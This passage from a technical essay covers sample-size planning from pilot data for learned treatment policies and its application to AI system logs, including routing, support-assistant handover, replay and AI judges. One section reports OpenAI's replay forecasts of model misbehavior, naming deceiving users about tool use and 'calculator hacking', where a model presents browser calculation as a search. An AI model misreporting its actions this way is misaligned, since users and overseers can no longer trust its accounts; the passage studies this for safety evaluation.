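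The setup was fairly easy. No action changed the later covariates or the gain from a later action, and the gains depended on continuous covariates, so no group of patients was exactly indifferent between the options. The models also included every covariate that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, so there was no unmeasured confounding, and there was no missing data. These are the results for the power condition, with a target of 90%:

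| True advantage over baseline | Pilot size | Median computed $n$ | Middle half of computed $n$ | Standard deviation | Pilots with no finite $n$ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta$ | 200 | 490 | 307–780 | 511 | 4% | 74% |
| $\eta$ | 400 | 571 | 410–802 | 408 | 1% | 83% |
| $1.5\eta$ | 200 | 141 | 131–151 | 18 | 0% | 99.8% |
| $1.5\eta$ | 400 | 116 | 109–123 | 11 | 0% | 100% |

Results for advantages of $2\eta$ and $2.5\eta$ were almost the same as those for $1.5\eta$. When the true advantage was exactly $\eta$, the mean computed sample size from pilots of 200 was 640, well above the median, because a few pilots gave very large sizes.

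The power figures cover only pilots that gave a finite sample size. No study would follow the other pilots, and counting them as failures lowers the power from 74% to 71% for pilots of 200 and from 83% to 82% for pilots of 400.

Rose and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the small pilots. The cap on the estimated advantage probably contributes too. If the policy were fixed and the standard deviation known, the cap would ensure that the computed size was always large enough for an advantage of $\eta$. The worst-case test differs because the program applies the cap separately at each value of the blip coefficients.

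The lowest confidence limit usually comes from coefficients at which the estimated value is well below the best estimate. If the pilot's estimate is about $\eta$ above the baseline, the simulated studies include these low values, and the computed size allows for them. If the pilot's estimate is far above the baseline, even the low values exceed the baseline by more than $\eta$. The cap then sets the advantage to exactly $\eta$ at all coefficients, which removes the low values from the calculation. This would explain why the median size dropped from 490 to 141 when the true advantage rose to $1.5\eta$, and then stayed the same.

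A study of 141 patients is large enough if the true advantage is $1.5\eta$. But a pilot can show an advantage of $1.5\eta$ by luck when the true advantage is $\eta$, and the study will then be too small.

The company that routes requests between two language models would have the same problem. In the earlier example with an evenly randomized log, the program computes a sample size of about 3,600 requests if the large model's estimated advantage over the baseline in the pilot is 0.3 points, the same size as the margin. If the estimated advantage is a full point, the program computes only about 1,050. If the true advantage is 0.3 points, a study of 1,050 requests has a 25% chance of passing the test.

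### Why the near-optimality sizes are too large

For near-optimality, Rose and colleagues tried three values of the tolerated loss $\varepsilon$, again with a target of 90%.

| Tolerated loss $\varepsilon$ | Mean $n$, pilots of 200 | Mean $n$, pilots of 400 | Learned policies within $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,845 | 1,320 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 754 | 543 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 431 | 321 | 100% |

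With no failures in 500 repetitions, the true failure rate is probably below 0.6%, although the condition allows 10%. The studies were therefore larger than necessary, but how much larger is unknown because the simulation did not include smaller ones.

The sizes are too large because the program uses the spread, which is the gap between the highest and lowest estimation errors across the whole confidence region, instead of estimating the learned policy's loss. In this simulation, the spread shrank more slowly than the loss normally does. Cutting $\varepsilon$ from 0.7 to 0.3 multiplied the computed size by 4.3 for pilots of 200. If the loss is proportional to $1/n$, as in regular cases, the same cut requires only 2.3 times as many patients. The excess therefore grows as the tolerance gets stricter.

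The policies in this simulation had nine blip coefficients. When a policy has only one, as in the router example, the same calculation can give a sample size that is far too small.

### Pilots of fifty patients

In their 2019 paper on randomized trials with two decisions, Rose and colleagues used pilots of only 50 patients. They tested the resampling procedure on two simulated populations, one that satisfied the normality assumptions of their simpler formula and one whose heavy-tailed noise violated them.

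When the true advantage equaled the margin, 42% of pilots from the first population and 34% from the second gave no finite sample size. Power among the remaining pilots was 85% and 84%, respectively. Counting all pilots, the chance of a successful study was therefore 49% in the first population and 56% in the second. Even with a true advantage of $1.5\eta$, 41% of pilots from the second population gave no finite size.

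These shares are surprisingly high, given that in the first population the model-based estimate used in the simpler formula would fall below the baseline in only about 4% of pilots of 50. The resampling procedure uses a different estimate, which may be noisier. The search may also have recorded some very large sizes as infinite, since the finite sizes varied little, with a standard deviation of 112 around a mean of 382.

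The simpler formula needs the pilot only to estimate the standard deviation $\sigma$. This worked well in the first population, where pilots of 50 led to 87% power, compared with 90% when $\sigma$ was known. In the heavy-tailed population, the formula gives 275 patients with the true $\sigma$, but it gave only 78 on average when $\sigma$ was estimated from pilots, and power fell to 72%. Small samples from a heavy-tailed distribution often miss the rare extreme values that account for much of its variance. When the formula used the standard deviation of outcomes under standard care instead, it gave 159 patients on average, and power was 93%.

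The share of near-optimal policies was also below target in the heavy-tailed population. When $\sigma$ was estimated from a pilot, 86% to 89% of learned policies were within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in three of the four settings.

### The Kaiser Permanente study

The depression study shows that few of the records in a large archive may be usable. Kaiser Permanente Washington had records of 82,691 patients who started antidepressant treatment from 2008 through 2018. All were at least 13 years old, had a recent diagnosis of a depressive disorder and had filled no antidepressant prescription in the previous year, not counting three drugs mainly prescribed for other conditions.

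The first decision was whether to prescribe a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), which about three quarters of the patients received, or an antidepressant of another class. The second was whether to switch drugs or add another. The policy could use age, gender, the initial symptom score and any recent diagnosis of an anxiety disorder.

Most patients lacked the necessary records:

| Group | Patients |
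|---|---|
| Started treatment | 82,691 |
| Had an initial symptom score | 34,541 |
| Also had a full year of follow-up | 25,784 |
| Also had a score about one year after starting | 8,511 |
| Also stayed on treatment and changed it at most once | 2,008 |

Rose and colleagues drew a random pilot of 400 from the last group. In the pilot, the estimated value of the optimal policy was $-6.67$, 3.33 points better than the baseline of $-10$, but the difference was not significant. Based on this pilot, the recommended study size was at least 5,230 patients.

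Only 2.4% of the original patients had usable records. At that rate, a study with 5,230 usable records needs about 215,000 patients starting treatment, 2.6 times as many as Kaiser Permanente Washington recorded in eleven years. Certifying the learned policy would require the higher threshold of $-9$ and roughly 11,800 usable records, or about 486,000 patients.

The sample size of 5,230 also comes from a single pilot, and Rose and colleagues do not report how much it would change with a different 400 of the 2,008 patients. The estimated advantage of 3.33 is close to the margin of 3, and in their simulation the computed sizes varied most when the true advantage equaled the margin. If the required size is inversely proportional to the square of the advantage, an estimated advantage of 2 points would have given about 11,800 patients for the original power condition.

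Rose and colleagues warn that the pilot may not represent the population, because follow-up scores were missing and some people followed none of the treatment sequences under study. This could bias the learned policy. They assume the pilot is representative to illustrate the method, and advise against interpreting the learned policy clinically.

One suggestion is to increase the sample size according to how much data is missing and how informative the gaps are. Another is to combine the bootstrap with multiple imputation, which fills in the missing values several times using a statistical model. A larger sample makes up for lost records but doesn't remove selection bias. If patients who keep taking their drugs and return for a questionnaire do better than the others, a larger study of such patients will give a more precise but still biased estimate.

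### Sample size as an estimate

*How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?* (Liu and Yamamoto, 2026) studies the choice of sample size from pilot data in a simpler setting, a randomized experiment with one treatment and two equal groups. Of 580 political science study plans registered in 2024 that discussed sample size, 84 took the expected effect from a pilot or an earlier study.

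Let $\hat\tau$ be the pilot's estimate of the effect in standard deviations of the outcome. For 80% power and a two-sided 5% level, the usual formula for the total sample size is

$$\hat n = \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\hat\tau^2} \approx \frac{31.4}{\hat\tau^2}.$$

An estimate half as large as the true effect makes $\hat n$ four times the required sample size, and an estimate twice as large as the true effect makes it a quarter of the required size. Liu and Yamamoto prove that $\hat n$ has no finite expected value, because estimates close to zero give extremely large sample sizes.

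The estimated power of a study with a fixed size is also biased, and the direction of the bias depends on the unknown true effect. With a true effect of 0.25 and 900 participants, the true power is 96%, but estimates from pilots of 50 were about 20 percentage points too low on average, with a standard error of about 35 points. Standard corrections such as the bootstrap and the jackknife did not reliably reduce the bias. Knowing the outcome's true standard deviation didn't help much either, but knowing the true effect removed most of the bias.

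Liu and Yamamoto also simulated the computed sample sizes, but the results disagree with their own formula for the error of a pilot. The formula gives $\hat\tau$ a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{n_0}$, or 0.2 for a pilot of 100. In the simulation with a true effect of 0.125, the middle 90% of estimates ran from $-1.16$ to 1.42, about four times as wide a range as the formula implies. The last column below gives the sample sizes that follow from the formula.

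| True effect | Size actually needed | Pilot size | Middle 90% of $\hat n$, as reported | Middle 90% of $\hat n$, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2,008 | 100 | 12–7,109 | 150–135,000 |
| 0.125 | 2,008 | 5,000 | 311–170,683 | 1,070–5,100 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 16–97 | 26–40 |

Even with the correction, a pilot of 100 gives almost no information about the required sample size when the effect is 0.125, and the median effect in published survey experiments was only about 0.18. Large pilots are much more accurate than the reported figures suggest, but in this example even a pilot of 5,000, more than twice the size of the planned study, leaves a fivefold range for the required size.

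Researchers often continue only if a pilot looks promising but is not yet significant, for instance with a $t$-statistic between 1 and 2. This makes the computed sizes look more reasonable, but Liu and Yamamoto point out that the pilot data then add nothing. By the formula above, any pilot with a $t$-statistic in that range leads to a study about 2 to 8 times its size, so the planner knows the range before collecting any data. The practice also discards useful treatments, since 40% of pilots of 100 have a $t$-statistic below 1 when the true effect is 0.25.

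Liu and Yamamoto recommend choosing the effect to detect on substantive grounds and using the pilot only to estimate the standard deviation of the outcome. A researcher who instead computes the sample size from an estimated effect should report a standard error for that sample size.

### Which of these problems the cap solves

The cap at $\eta$ deals with pilots that overestimate the effect of a fixed policy. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how large such overestimates can be. An earlier study of 919 website visits found that rounding the corners of web elements raised the click rate by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues ran three experiments on rounded buttons, with 1.9 to 2.8 million users each, and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

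The original click rate was 7.19%. With 80% power, their formula gives about 680 users per group for detecting a 55% increase, which is the sample size a planner who relied on the small study would have chosen. If the smallest increase worth detecting is 2%, the cap raises the number to 516,325. Kohavi and colleagues recommend basing this minimum on the results of similar past experiments.

The cap gives less protection for a learned policy because it can hide the low points in the confidence region. It also doesn't help when a pilot underestimates the advantage. If the estimated advantage is small but positive, the computed size can be arbitrarily large, so Liu and Yamamoto's result about infinite expected values probably also applies to the finite sizes from this procedure. The median in the three-decision simulation is therefore a better summary than the mean of 640 or the standard deviation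 of 511, both of which could change a lot with another 500 pilots.

Both problems have the same solution, which Rose and colleagues did not test. The power condition concerns an advantage of $\eta$, whatever the pilot's estimate is. The program can therefore use an artificial baseline exactly $\eta$ below the pilot's best estimate, $\hat V_{n_0}(\hat\psi)$. In the simulated test statistic, this means replacing $\min\{\hat V_{n_0}(\psi)-B_0,\ \eta\}$ with

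$$\hat V_{n_0}(\psi)-\hat V_{n_0}(\hat\psi)+\eta .$$

The low points stay separated from the best estimate, and disappointing pilot results no longer lead to an infinite sample size. In the router example, the program would give about 3,600 requests whether the large model's estimated score in the pilot was 0.1 points or a full point above the baseline. The final test would still use the real baseline.

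This version requires more records than the original when the pilot shows a large advantage. The planner also can't tell from it that the study may be futile, and has to check the pilot's estimate separately. Errors in the pilot's estimates of the standard deviation and the blip coefficients still affect the result.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to run a larger pilot. In the three-decision simulation, adding 200 patients to the pilot raised power from 74% to 83% and reduced the standard deviation of the computed sample size by a fifth.

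Published rules for pilot sizes are of little use here, because they usually assume that the pilot only has to estimate the standard deviation. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, looked for the pilot size that minimizes the total number of patients in the pilot and the main trial together. For 90% power and a two-sided 5% level, they recommend:

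| Standardized effect in the main trial | Pilot patients per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 75 |
| 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 10 |

In their worked example, which has an effect of 0.25, a pilot of 24 patients leads to a main trial of 760, for a total of 784. A pilot of 46 leads to a main trial of 716, for a total of 762. The larger pilot reduces the total by 22 patients because it estimates the variance more precisely, so the main trial needs a smaller safety allowance. A pilot for a learned policy also has to estimate how the gain varies between people, which takes many more records.

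The safety allowance can also come from an upper confidence limit for the variance. If the pilot's estimate $s^2$ has $k$ degrees of freedom, roughly the number of records, the upper limit with confidence $X$ is

$$s_U^2 = \frac{k}{\chi^2_{1-X,\,k}}\,s^2 ,$$

where $\chi^2_{1-X,k}$ is the $1-X$ quantile of the chi-squared distribution. Using $s_U^2$ in the textbook formula gives the main study its target power for at least a share $X$ of pilots. With $X=80\%$, this adds about 35% to the sample size for a pilot of 24, 21% for a pilot of 50 and 6% for a pilot of 400. Whitehead and colleagues prefer a smaller correction, which achieves the target power on average over pilots.

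These corrections assume normally distributed outcomes. In the heavy-tailed population, the required sample size was 3.5 times the average size computed from pilots of 50, and using a 95% upper limit would have increased the computed size by only 45%.

Planners can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the computed sample size varies. They resample the pilot to draw new pilots of the same size, compute a sample size from each, and report the quartiles of those sizes and the share of resampled pilots that give no finite size. The estimated spread is approximate because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable near the kink.

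This remedy needs no extra records, but it can take a lot of computation. With one decision, ten candidate sizes and 500 resamples for each, 200 repetitions require a million model fits. With several decisions, the inner bootstrap raises the number of fits to 500 million. A cautious planner can use the upper quartile instead of the median. For pilots of 200 in the three-decision simulation with an advantage of $\eta$, this would raise the sample size from 490 patients to 780.

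A study can also start with a provisional sample size and revise it partway. One tool for this is *conditional power*, the probability that the final test will pass given the data so far and an assumption about the rest. *Conditional power for assessing population interventions* notes that statisticians have recommended it for observational studies that may need an unplanned interim analysis.

Suppose a company is testing a fixed policy on 857 trajectories, with a standard deviation of 3 and a margin of 0.3. Halfway through, the estimated advantage is only 0.15. If the true advantage is 0.3, the test still has a 78% chance of passing. If it is 0.15, the chance is 40%, and the company may want to collect more data. But the halfway estimate has a standard error of 0.14, so a new sample size based on it would again be very noisy. Recalculating the sample size with only the standard deviation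 updated avoids most of this noise.

Testing partway through can also raise the error rate. If the company tests at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, a policy no better than the baseline has about an 8% chance of passing at least once. Testing at 2.5% each time keeps the total below 5%, but a study that runs to the end then needs 23% more trajectories for the same power in its final test. The company could instead use the first part of the data only to set the sample size, but the final test would then exclude those records.

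## Applying the procedure to the logs of an AI system

Rose and colleagues designed their procedure for patients, and nobody appears to have published a study applying it to the logs of an AI system. The case for using it there is inferred from the form of the data, since conversation logs, like medical records, contain contexts, choices and outcomes. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, draw the same parallel for model routing, where the outcome is a utility such as a preference score minus a penalty for delay. They describe assistants that search, call tools and route requests as making a sequence of such choices.

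The closest existing calculation comes from Bourigault and Bourigault, who certify that a routing policy keeps most requests within a budget. They used RouterBench, a dataset of 36,481 prompts with the results of five models on each, and simulated logs by choosing among the models at random. To have a 90% chance of certifying one of 32 candidate policies, they needed about 1,900 logged requests when 95% of requests had to stay within the budget and 8,600 when 99% had to. They found these numbers by trying different log sizes on data where every outcome was known. They note that planning a study in advance would require an independent pilot.

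### From patients to conversations

Suppose a company runs a support assistant that decides twice per conversation whether to hand the user over to a human agent. The outcome is 1 if the assistant solves the problem, 0.5 if a human solves it, and 0 if it goes unsolved. Human solutions score lower because the agent's time costs money. If they also scored 1, the best policy might be to hand over every conversation.

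| Ingredient | Depression study | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | One patient's year of treatment | One conversation |
| First decision | SSRI or another drug | Hand over or answer the first message |
| Second decision | Change the treatment or not | Hand over or answer the user's reply |
| History | Age, gender, symptoms, anxiety | Topic, account type, earlier messages |
| Outcome | Negative of the symptom score | 1, 0.5 or 0 |
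| Baseline | −10 | 0.70, the present average |

The assistant currently solves 60% of problems, humans solve 20%, and 20% remain unsolved. The mean outcome is therefore 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The company wants to detect an improvement of 0.04.

Rose and colleagues assume that both actions are possible at every decision. This assumption fails when the assistant hands over a conversation at the first decision, because that conversation has no second decision. The analyst can fit the second-stage model only to the conversations that the assistant still handles after the first decision, and set the second regret to zero for the others. The second-stage estimates then use fewer records than the first-stage estimates.

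With a 5% level and 90% power, the textbook formula gives about 860 conversations for a policy fixed in advance. For a policy learned from the same data, the regular formulas give about 1,770, with the threshold raised from 0.70 to 0.712 and a 10% bound on false certification. The worst-case test of Rose and colleagues would probably need more. Both figures assume that the estimates are as precise as if the new policy had handled the conversations, so poor overlap would raise them.

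### Why free text does not work as an action

The assistant also chooses the words of each answer, but the procedure cannot treat those words as the action. The procedure compares two options per decision and models the gain from one over the other as a linear function of a few features. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Almost every answer in the log will be unique, so there is no group of similar users who got the same answer and no reference answer to compare it with.

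The analyst could replace the text of each answer with a feature such as its length. The estimated effect of a long answer would then depend on how else the long answers in the log differed from the short ones, for example in detail or repetition. A new model's long answers might differ in other ways, so the estimate might not apply to it.

Weighting the log by the probability of each answer does not work well either. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. A standard weighting method put pairs of policies in the right order 38% of the time. Stabilizing the weights raised this to 47%, still no better than guessing. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated AI judge got 94% of pairs right. The computed probabilities were also unreliable. When the new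 policy was a copy of the logging policy, the weights should all have been equal, but they varied enough to reduce the effective sample size to 26% of the records. Landesberg and Narayan think estimation from logs may still work for short outputs and for choices among tools.

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) limits each query to a fixed list of possible answers, such as the most frequent ones. This makes it possible to compute how likely each model is to give each answer, and to reuse human rankings of one model's answers to evaluate another model. However, a new model gets no credit for a good answer that is not on the list. The first experiments used seven possible answers and 3,000 records by default.

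The company can also hold the text generator fixed and evaluate only the choices around it. "Answer" then means "send whatever this generator writes", and the company can compare that with handing over. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for a health coach by reducing each action to one of eight combinations of four tool options and two styles. With eight options, the procedure of Rose and colleagues would need either a simpler choice, such as tool or no tool, or an extension with several blip functions per decision. Each additional function adds coefficients to estimate from the pilot data.

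### Recorded choices and replayed prompts

A company can use a log in two ways. Off-policy estimation, which includes the pilot-based procedure, uses the recorded choices and their outcomes. In *replay*, the company keeps only the recorded prompts, runs the new model on them and scores the new answers.

Replay needs no propensities, and it works for free text because the new model writes its own answers. But users never see those answers, so there is no user outcome, only a score from a human or AI grader. For the support assistant, replay can show which conversations a new rule would hand over, but not whether the human agents would have solved those users' problems. The recorded choices can provide evidence about that, because agents handled some similar conversations.

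The sample size for replay is closer to that of a benchmark. If the old and new models both answer every prompt, the relevant standard deviation is that of the difference between their scores. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the correlation between them is 0.5, the difference also has a standard deviation of 0.4, and 857 prompts are enough to detect a mean difference of 0.04. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) presents a Python library for this kind of planning, which simulates evaluations and estimates the smallest difference they can detect.

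Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how replay can estimate a user outcome. Let $r(x,m)$ be the average outcome when users with context $x$ receive output $m$, estimated from a small experiment that assigns models at random. The value of model $a$ in context $x$ is then

$$q(x,a)=\mathbb E_{M\sim p(\cdot\mid x,a)}[\,r(x,M)\,],$$

where replay supplies the outputs $M$. The experiment and the replay are enough to identify the value. A large log of models that users chose for themselves can make the estimate of $r$ more precise, but it cannot replace the experiment. The theorem requires the experiment to include outputs like those the replayed model produces. It also covers only a single exchange, because in later turns the user's earlier reactions influence the output.

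This limit applies to the support assistant's second decision. The user's recorded reply responds to the old model's first answer, so a new model that answered differently would probably have received a different reply. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly the recorded continuation stops being valid for coding agents. She stopped an agent partway through a task, rebuilt its working environment and let a different model continue. As a control, she let the original model continue from the same point.

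When the switch came early in the task, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in about three quarters of cases, and only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps after the switch matched the new run. The controls, which reran the original small model, also diverged, in one setup more than 90% of the time, because that model did not repeat its actions reliably. But switching models changed the actions considerably more than rerunning the same model did.

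Gonuguntla also tested whether a model's own recorded run on a task predicted its result when it took over the task halfway through. The recorded runs predicted failure in all three cases where the switch led to success, and success in two cases where it led to failure. These are only five cases, and the agents solved at most 3% of the tasks, but the changes in the recorded steps do not depend on the success rate. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a simulator on logged tasks and running the new agent inside it. The estimate then depends on how accurately the simulator predicts the results of the new agent's actions.

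### OpenAI's tests on recorded conversations

OpenAI uses replay to predict how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader checked the response for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

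For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts usually got the direction of the change right. Among the kinds that OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts also covered, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases and those tests were right in 7. But over all 20 kinds, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

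The largest error concerned a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Chance would typically change a count of 35 in 100,000 turns by about 6, so a larger sample would not have corrected the forecast. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real one. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

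The ordinary sample size formula does not account for such errors because they do not shrink as the number of records grows. Williams and colleagues also replayed only one response per conversation, but in preliminary tests, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

For coding agents, another language model imitated the tools so that the candidate model could not damage live systems. When the imitating model had access to the original run, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, its imitation was realistic enough that an AI discriminator picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time. This result supports using replay to look for misbehavior in agents, but it does not measure whether users would be better off with the candidate model.

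### Several conversations per user and missing outcomes

Medical studies usually have one trajectory per patient, but the same person may contact a support assistant many times. If each user has $m$ conversations and the outcomes of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent conversations by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho .$$

With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4. The frozen policy then needs about 1,200 conversations instead of 860.

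Many users also leave without giving a rating or confirming that their problem is solved. If only a quarter of conversations have a recorded outcome, the company has to log four times as many, about 4,800. This calculation assumes that whether a user responds is unrelated to the outcome. If satisfied users are more likely to respond, the estimate will be biased, and a larger log will not remove the bias.

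The figure of 4,800 also assumes that a quarter of users rate all their conversations and the others rate none. If ratings are instead missing at random within each user's conversations, a rated conversation has on average only one other rated conversation from the same user, and the factor falls to 1.1. Uneven use has the opposite effect:

| Conversations and ratings | Clustering factor | Conversations to log |
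|---|---|---|
| One per user, a quarter rated | 1.00 | 3,430 |
| Five per user, each rated with probability 1/4 | 1.10 | 3,770 |
| Five per user, a quarter of users rate all | 1.40 | 4,800 |
| Half of users have one and half have nine, a quarter of each group rate all | 1.72 | 5,900 |

For the learned policy, the factor of 1.4 and the missing outcomes would raise 1,770 to about 9,900. A pilot of 400 logged conversations would lose information in the same way. It would contain about 100 outcomes from 20 users, equivalent to about 71 independent records.

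The pilot-based program therefore has to draw whole users, with all their conversations, instead of single conversations. Otherwise it treats correlated outcomes as independent and gives a sample size that is too small. The standard errors in the blip models also need to account for this correlation. If the company holds out part of the log for a final test, it should split the log by user, so that the policy is not tested on users whose conversations were used to train it.

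### A baseline that is itself an estimate

The depression study used a fixed clinical threshold as its baseline, but the support company's 0.70 is an average over past conversations. Suppose it comes from $m_0$ independent outcomes under the present policy, separate from the $n$ used to evaluate the new one. The difference between the two averages has variance $\sigma^2(1/n+1/m_0)$, so the required $n$ satisfies

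$$\frac1n=\frac1{857}-\frac1{m_0}.$$

If the baseline is an average of 10,000 outcomes, the evaluation needs about 940 conversations instead of 857. With 2,000 outcomes, it needs about 1,500 conversations. With 857 or fewer, no number of new conversations is enough. If the company ignores the error in the baseline and uses 857 outcomes for each average, a policy that is no better than the current one passes the test 12% of the time instead of 5%.

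These sample sizes count independent outcomes, so here too the company needs more conversations if outcomes are clustered or ratings are missing. If both averages come from the same log, their errors are usually correlated, so the company should estimate the difference directly and use the standard deviation of the conversations' contributions to it.

### Scores from an AI judge

An AI judge can score every conversation, including those without a rating. Random errors in its scores only add noise, but if it systematically scores the new policy's answers too high, scoring more conversations won't remove the error. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a judge that favors long answers. Without unbiased human ratings, nobody can tell from that judge's scores whether a change helped users or only made the answers longer.

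Suppose the new policy is no better than the baseline, but the judge overrates it by 0.02, half the margin. With 857 conversations, the new policy passes the 5% test 43% of the time. With four times as many, it passes 90% of the time, because the test more reliably detects the apparent improvement created by the judge's bias.

The company can correct the judge with a smaller random sample of real outcomes. It averages the judge's scores over $n$ conversations and adds the average error found in the $m$ conversations with known outcomes. If the errors are uncorrelated with the scores, the variance of this estimate is

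$$\frac{\sigma_J^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{m},$$

where $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance of the judge's scores and $\sigma_E^2$ that of its errors. Suppose each accounts for half of the outcome's variance of 0.16. With 5,000 judged conversations, the company then needs about 470 real outcomes instead of 857. More judging cannot reduce this number below about 430.

Landesberg and Narayan found that 95% confidence intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. When they calibrated the scores and widened the intervals to allow for calibration error, about 95% of the intervals contained it. Their "true" scores came from a stronger AI model, so the experiment does not measure how well either model's scores match people's. They recommend checking the judge separately for each new policy. In their benchmark, a calibration based on one policy also worked for three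 others, but it overestimated the score of a deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31 on average.

The accuracy figures for OpenAI's replay have a similar limitation. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that missed half of all cases both times could still have produced an accurate forecast of its own results. OpenAI also has AI judges look for recorded conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and then assess whether ChatGPT caused it. It uses mood to choose conversations to examine, not as a goal for the model. A company that used mood as the outcome for certification would need to check that mood reflects whether users got help.

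### Model versions that change during logging

A company may update its assistant every few weeks, whereas a drug stays the same during a study. If the text generator improves while the handover rule stays the same, the action "answer" has a different effect in March than in January. If we pool the logs from both months, we estimate the gain from handing over for a mixture of generators, although the company will release only one.

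Discarding the older records avoids this problem but reduces the sample size. At 400 conversations a week, collecting 4,800 takes twelve weeks. A company that updates the generator every six weeks never collects more than 2,400 from one version. It can instead pool the versions and let the blip functions depend on the version, but this adds coefficients and may widen the confidence region. It can also keep one version running for a random share of users until the study is complete.

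Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more over the life of one model than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model, may explain part of the variation within a model. A log should therefore record the model version, the system prompt and the available tools for every conversation.

In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) use logs of completed A/B tests, in which a company assigned options at random, to choose among policies that keep learning after release. They point out that the offline estimate describes a fixed rule, but the released policy changes with each new result. They therefore use the estimates to pick promising candidates, not as a guarantee of performance.

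### A pilot with seven users

A small AI pilot can contribute very little to a sample size calculation, as the health coach studied by Ozolcer and Bae illustrates. Seven students talked to the coach about their own health data over several days. The log has 350 turns, 280 of them rated, but only 23 sessions, and a session is the closest equivalent of a trajectory.

Ozolcer and Bae estimated the values of four policies on a combined score of user ratings, tool success and engagement. The estimate was 0.304 for always using a tool (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524) and 0.044 for never using one (−0.045 to 0.198). They evaluated each turn separately and do not claim to have estimated the long-run value of a policy.

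The interval for always using a tool implies a standard error of about 0.13. Detecting a margin of 0.1 with 90% power requires a standard error of 0.034, which takes about 350 sessions if the pilot's variance estimate is right. That estimate is based on only seven users. Even if users' average scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the variance runs from 0.42 to 4.8 times the estimate, so the required number of sessions could be anywhere from about 150 to 1,700.

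The study found that differences between users explained only 1.6% of the variance in ratings, which is a correlation of 0.016 between ratings from the same user. With seven users and 40 ratings per user, this gives a clustering factor of 1.6 and leaves the equivalent of about 170 independent ratings. If the true correlation were 0.1, the factor would be 4.9 and only 57 would remain. Seven users are too few to tell these two cases apart.

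Learning a policy is even harder. Ozolcer and Bae divided the seven users into four groups by health literacy and confidence in their own abilities, so at least one group contained a single person. In the group with low literacy and high confidence, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations compared with never using one. This might be a real difference between groups or a peculiarity of one or two students. The oversampling bootstrap could draw thousands of sessions from this pilot, but they would all come from the same seven people.

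## Overlap: how much a log says about a policy that acts differently

The support assistant needed about 4,800 logged conversations to certify a policy fixed in advance, before any allowance for poor overlap. The size of that allowance depends on how often the logging policy took the actions the new policy would take.

### Actions the log never contains

Suppose the assistant hands over every conversation that mentions a refund, 10% of the total, and the new policy would answer these itself. The log then contains no outcomes of answering refund questions. If the new policy's mean outcome is 0.76 in the other 90% of conversations, its value is 0.684 plus 0.1 times its mean outcome in refund conversations, which is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. The value is therefore between 0.684 and 0.784, a range that includes the baseline of 0.70. More records would make the estimate of 0.76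 more precise but would not narrow this range.

The usual estimators still produce a single number. Inverse propensity weighting gives 0.684, because it counts the missing conversations as zeros. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost) shows that the bias equals the mean outcome of the unlogged actions times how often the new policy takes them. If zero is the worst possible outcome, this bias can only lower the estimate, so a one-sided test keeps its level. In the depression study, where outcomes ran from −24 to 0, inverse propensity weighting would count a missing patient as having no symptoms, and the estimate would be too high. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 0.76, but this assumes that refund conversations go as well as the others.

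The simplest solution is to have the new policy hand over refund conversations too. Overlap then holds, and the company can certify the policy for everything else. Otherwise, the company has to let the assistant answer a random share of refund questions and log the results.

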